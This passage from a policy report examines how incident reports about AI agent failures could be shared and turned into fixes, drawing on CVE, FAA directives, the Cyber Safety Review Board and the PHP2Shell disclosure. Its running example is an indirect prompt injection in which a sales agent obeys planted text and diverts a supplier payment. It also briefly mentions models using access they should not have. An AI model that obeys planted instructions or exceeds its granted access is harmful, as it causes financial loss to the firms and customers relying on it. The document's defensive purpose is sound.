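None of these schemes has a reporting trigger written for failures between agents. Such a failure qualifies only if one agent broke into something or the harm was severe. The legal duties fall almost entirely on developers, although the firms that connect agents choose the permissions and approvals that determine how much damage a bad message can do.

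A wider trigger would bring in more reports, but a sharing body could probably handle them. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have been reviewing tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, most with no known harm, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. If SAFE received 30,000 short reports a year and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the first reading would take 15,000 hours, the work of about eight full-time analysts. NASA already receives 30,000 reports in less than four months.

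Firms that report would bear a larger cost, because they would have to store traces, investigate incidents and pay lawyers. This may be why the specialists surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident sharing second in importance but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. Irregular employs some of the paper's authors and has a declared interest in its recommendations. It would also be among the evaluators that SAFE invites to report, so it could bear some of these costs.

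### What a firm that only uses agents would learn

In 2027, California is due to start publishing anonymized, aggregated yearly summaries of the catastrophic-risk incidents reported to it. The factory's security manager will be able to read these summaries, but not the reports held by the EU's authorities. Gold Eagle may lead to useful patches for the factory's software, but the manager won't learn from them how the agents behave together.

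The public databases would offer more practical lessons. The manager could learn from the PocketOS case, for instance, to check which keys each agent can find and what those keys allow. The Forum's work would help the factory indirectly, through models that are harder to deceive, but the manager couldn't tell which failures the new model resists or which permissions still need tightening.

SAFE could help most if it launches and publishes its planned tests. Its early findings would probably come from laboratories and their contractors, so the manager would have to adapt them to the factory. For example, a recommendation that test agents contact only approved targets would become a rule that the factory's payment agent pays only accounts on the supplier list. Someone who understands both agents and purchasing could quickly see the connection, but many small firms don't employ anyone like that.

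The supplier's other customers most need a warning about the filter order, because they may be about to pay the same thief. At present, the factory can help them more by telephoning the supplier than by relying on any rule in the table. Only SAFE's duty to notify affected organisations as soon as possible comes close to helping them within hours. It would work only if the supplier were a member, the draft counted a diverted payment as an incident, and the supplier discovered that its own sales agent was sending out the false account number.

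## From shared reports to fewer repeated failures

Suppose the supplier finds the planted line and sends a full record of the filter order to a sharing body. Another factory is no safer until somebody there changes a setting or a rule. Software security and aviation have established methods for turning reports into such changes, but those methods depend on knowing exactly which systems have the problem and what would fix it.

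### Six steps after a report

1. Group similar cases. An analyst has twelve reports, including the diverted filter payment, a refund that went to the wrong card and a salary that went to a stranger's account. Sorting them by industry would hide the pattern, which is that an agent accepted new payment details from a message.
2. Find the control that failed. The analyst asks which safeguard would have stopped each case. Suppose a person confirming the new details would have stopped nine of the twelve, and screening documents for planted text only four.
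3. Write a recommendation. "Payment services should refuse a new account until a person has confirmed it" gives a firm something to do. "Take care with payment agents" does not.
4. Turn it into a test or a configuration. The test sends a firm's purchasing agent an offer with a changed account number. The configuration makes the payment service refuse unconfirmed accounts by default.
5. Revise the standard, so that customers and auditors start asking for the control.
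6. Check adoption. A few months later, someone runs the test at a sample of firms and counts new cases.

Small firms benefit most from the fourth step, because a manager who can install a ready-made rule in an afternoon may not have time to work out what a ten-page report means for the factory's agents.

### Software flaws: a number and a deadline

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which MITRE started in 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. CVE-2026-109618, for example, is one of two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Firms can use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, and scanning software can check thousands of machines for it.

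Few organisations can fix every flaw in the catalogue quickly, so in 2021 CISA started a shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, and gave federal agencies deadlines to fix the flaws on it. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

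CISA (2026) updated these rules on 10 June, warning that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Is the flaw on the list of exploited ones?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so an agency only has to work out the first. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that an agency has three days to fix the flaw if all four answers are the worst possible. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that other deadlines run up to 60 days, and that some low-risk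 flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies got 180 days to prepare, until 7 December 2026.

For some flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix. A similar check would help with AI agents. A factory that starts confirming new accounts should also search its records for accounts its agents have already accepted from a message.

The list lags behind attacks because CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it. CISA added the two PHP flaws on 26 October, five days after the fixes came out, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026).

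### Aircraft accidents: an order to every owner

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA ordered airlines to stop flying about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until they had inspected the panels. The NTSB took another month to report that four bolts had probably been missing.

The FAA's order was an airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule that identifies the aircraft or part, the danger, the action owners must take and the deadline. Nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. Owners must keep records of the work, so inspectors can check whether each aircraft complies. The NTSB can only make recommendations. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must respond to them within 90 days but may refuse to carry them out.

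The FAA knew which aircraft had the panel, so it could act before anyone knew the full cause. Nobody has a similar list of firms whose purchasing agents use a particular model and add-on. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends internal registries of agents, which would at least let each firm check whether a warning applies to it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the NTSB, to review major cyber incidents. Its members came from government and the private sector, and it had no power to make companies cooperate. It finished three reviews. Greene, who helped design the board and later served on it, describes them in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025).

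The first two reviews covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large organisations with simple tricks. The third, published in 2024, had the clearest effect. It examined how Chinese hackers had stolen tens of thousands of US government emails from Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture. In response, Microsoft's chief executive told all employees to put security ahead of other priorities.

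This was a real achievement for an advisory board, but the change came at the company that had failed. Greene gives no comparable example of another company changing its practice because of a review. A change of priorities is also weaker evidence than a fall in break-ins.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into US telecoms networks. The dismissal memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Senators asked the administration to restore the board in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2025).

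Greene thinks the board's biggest design mistake was its closeness to CISA. During the response to the telecoms intrusions, companies worried that anything they told CISA would reach the board, and they were more comfortable talking to the FBI and the NSA. Greene recommends moving the board's staff out of CISA, giving the board a limited power to demand evidence, and starting reviews only once an incident is over.

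Two bills from autumn 2026 would create a successor. Senator Markey's would set up a five-member board that could demand evidence, would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary system for anonymised reports of near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. A bipartisan bill followed in November, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). Having one board both demand evidence and collect voluntary reports could bring back the problem that Greene describes, since a firm may not volunteer a near miss to people who can then demand its records, so the board would need to keep the two functions clearly separate.

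### Why an agent's failure may have no patch

A CVE number refers to a flaw in particular versions of a program, and an airworthiness directive refers to a particular part. Installing the right update or replacement part removes the defect. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says agents are different. When a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, he says, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish, because the failure is often a behaviour that varies from run to run.

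This makes a repair hard to confirm. Even 300 replays without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1% (0.99^300 is about 5%), and only for that planted line and that version of the agent.

A new model can also bring a failure back. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams using Claude Opus 4.6 fell much further behind single agents than teams using the older Opus 4.1. A firm that tested its team on the older model and then upgraded could have been badly surprised by the larger gap.

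Krell's description fits the model's behaviour better than it fits the rest of the system. The filter payment could be diverted only because the sales agent obeyed a planted instruction and the payment service accepted an unconfirmed account. The agent's weakness may disappear and return as models change, but the payment service's behaviour is an ordinary setting that the factory can change once and keep through later model upgrades.

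### What firms can share instead

| What firms share | Example for the filter order | After a change of model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scenario | An offer with a changed account number | Run it again | Developers may train models to pass a published test |
| Permission setting | The payment agent can pay only confirmed accounts | Still works | Each firm has to connect it to its own supplier list |
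| Detection rule | Raise an alert when an account number first appeared in a message | Usually still works | False alarms; may come too late to stop a payment |
| Entry in an attack catalogue | "Planted text in a document" | Still accurate | Describes the attack without stopping it |

Under SAFE's draft, most of these would be published. Permission settings are probably the most valuable because they don't depend on how the model behaves. Test scenarios come next, since a firm can rerun them after every upgrade. Assessors could publish some versions and withhold others to make it harder for developers to train for the test.

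MITRE ATLAS is the best-known attack catalogue for AI. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS groups techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and links them to real cases and possible defences. It classifies planting text in a document as a form of "indirect prompt injection". If the factory, a hospital and a bank all use that label, an analyst can find their reports with one search.

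ATLAS gives attacks something like the common names that CVE gives flaws. A firm can use a CVE number to find out which versions to replace, but after reading an ATLAS entry it still has to work out whether its own agents are vulnerable. Failures without an attacker would need a different catalogue, organised by the limit the agent broke.

Detection rules can spread quickly. By the time PHP released its fixes, the internet company Cloudflare had already given all its customers, including those on free plans, rules to block the known attacks, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Fastly's *PHP2Shell* explains that these attacks were hard to recognise because they work by making a request fail at a specific moment and contain no fixed text to search for. About a third of the traffic from tools named after the flaws was labelled defensive by its senders. Rules for agents would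 face similar problems, since planted instructions can take any wording and a genuine change of bank details looks much like a false one.

Someone also has to make the material easy to find. The specialists in *AI Security Priorities* ranked an open collection of trusted tools and guidance as the most cost-effective priority. Gekker and colleagues note that cost and a lack of staff can keep firms from adopting existing fixes.

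### How many repeats a report might prevent

Suppose 200 firms have a set-up like the factory's, and each has a 5% chance of suffering the same failure. Without sharing, the expected number of repeats is 200 × 0.05 = 10. A shared lesson prevents a repeat only if someone reports the original incident, the lesson arrives in time, the firm acts on it and the control works. If these have chances of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the expected number of repeats avoided per incident is

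10 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84

These inputs are illustrative and don't look especially pessimistic, but more than nine of the ten repeats would still happen. The table shows what would happen if one step became perfect and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Assumed chance | Repeats avoided if this step reached 100% | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the incident | 40% | 2.10 | None for agents |
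| The lesson arrives in time | 50% | 1.68 | None for agents |
| The firm acts | 60% | 1.40 | 37% of PHP servers fixed after about two weeks |
| The control works | 70% | 1.20 | In *AgentWorm*, 43% for a warning and 100% for isolation |

Because the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, the share of repeats avoided can't exceed the chance at the weakest step. If firms report only 40% of incidents, sharing can prevent at most four of the ten repeats, even if every other step works perfectly. Raising all four chances by ten percentage points would double the number of repeats avoided to 1.68 out of ten.

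The best figures on whether firms act come from PHP2Shell. By early November, about 29 million of the 46 million vulnerable servers that the scanning company Censys could assess still had the flaws, @IT reports. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of the exposed servers remained unpatched on 19 November. Scans from outside can miscount servers, and one negligent firm may run thousands of them. These were among the most publicised software flaws in years, and a free fix was available. Firms are probably less likely to act on a recommendation about agents.

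The 43% in the last step is how much the most specific warning reduced the attack's success rate in the *AgentWorm* trials. If 37% of firms act but only add such a warning, the estimate falls to 0.32 repeats avoided. If they isolate their agents instead, it is 0.74, so the choice of control matters a great deal, at least against that attack. Nobody has measured the number of similar firms or their chance of failure.

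The calculation also assumes firms that act are as likely to fail as those that don't. Careful firms are probably more likely to act and less likely to fail. Suppose the 120 firms that act each have a 3% chance of failure and the other 80 each have an 8% chance. The expected number of repeats is still 10, but only 3.6 of them would be at firms that act, so the number avoided falls from 0.84 to 0.50. If one shared flaw hits every firm within an hour, as in the common-cause example, almost no lessons arrive in time.

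A single firm gains little by acting on the report. If it has a 5% chance of losing $5,600 and the control works 70% of the time, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.7 × $5,600 = $196. That would pay for installing a ready-made rule but probably not for having an engineer write one. Preparing the rule once for all 200 firms may therefore do more good than asking them all to read the report.

### When a warning helps attackers

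A published account of how an agent failed can also show attackers what to try. The PHP flaws are a recent example of this risk. Researchers found them in August with the help of AI, and the PHP project planned to release fixes on 22 October. Most of the times below come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and Fastly.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server at Amazon records an attempted attack |
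| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif, a company that helped find the flaws, accidentally publishes a video of an attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly first sees a scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, which had early access to the fix, publishes it more than six hours ahead of schedule |
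| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fixes to everyone |

Attacks increased much more after the official release than after the leak. Cloudflare's chief executive reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. So even a well-run disclosure would have helped attackers, because they can study a fix to find the flaw.

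The damage was smaller than many people feared. Three weeks later, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, though others may still be found. @IT describes a report that attackers had breached 25 firewalls and management servers in four countries. Experts told ITPro that the attack was harder on live systems than in demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much credit the defenders deserve.

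The Australian Signals Directorate and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, used the warning to issue alerts before the fixes were out, according to iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026). The UK's NCSC urged organisations that couldn't fix their systems right away to consider taking them offline.

Secrecy also carried risks. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not seen it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Amazon's decoy also recorded an attack three days before the public leak, so at least one attacker apparently didn't need the leak. As AI makes flaws easier to find, keeping one secret will give maintainers less time to fix it before attackers find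 it.

A better response to the risk is to share information in stages. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* defends the Traffic Light Protocol, a system of colour labels that FS-ISAC also uses, and argues that embargoes work because participants choose to respect them. But people can't choose to respect an embargo they don't know about. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant behind one of the first public posts said a contact had told them there was no embargo. Anyone who passes on restricted information has to pass on the restriction too.

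Staged sharing is harder for agents because an embargo on a software flaw ends when the fix comes out, but a failure of behaviour may never have a fix. A sharing body could set a fixed period instead. In the filter order example, it could tell every firm at once to confirm new accounts, which would give a thief little help. It could send the exact wording of the planted text only to model developers and assessors for, say, 30 days, so they could test their systems before others saw it.

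### The same defence everywhere

A common standard can also give every firm the same blind spot. SecurityWeek reported that Google warned of "monoculture" risks in response to the review board's inquiry into Microsoft. The concern is reasonable, although Google competes with Microsoft and would gain if customers bought from more vendors.

Suppose 100 firms each design their own defence, and a new attack has a 10% chance of getting past each one independently. On average the attack succeeds at 10 firms, and it almost never succeeds at more than 25. Now suppose a common standard gives all the firms the same, better defence, which the attack has a 4% chance of getting past. If it does, it succeeds at all 100 firms. The average number of firms breached falls to 4, but the chance that all 100 are breached rises from practically zero to 4%.

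Approving more than one defence would make it less likely that all the firms fail together. If half the firms confirmed new accounts by telephone and the other half used a bank's account-name check, a thief who could divert telephone calls might still fail the bank's check. If each method had an independent 4% chance of failing, the average would stay at 4 firms, but the chance that all 100 fail would drop from 4% to 0.16%. However, the chance that at least half the firms fail would nearly double, from 4% to 7.8%. An insurer or a government that could cope with 50 failures but not 100 would still be better off with two defences.

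PHP2Shell shows how shared software can expose many systems to the same attack, while differences between those systems can limit its reach. Most websites use PHP, but their settings differ, and whether the attack works depends on details such as how a server manages memory. According to the security company Kaspersky, whose findings @IT summarises, attackers selected only 240 targets from about 19,000 devices they had found, and an attack that works everywhere would be hard to write.

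Those differences also slowed the repair. Tom's Hardware reports that about 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported, and many teams struggled to confirm that they were safe after patching. A standard for agents could therefore set strict rules for how firms receive and test fixes, while letting them choose between several good defences.
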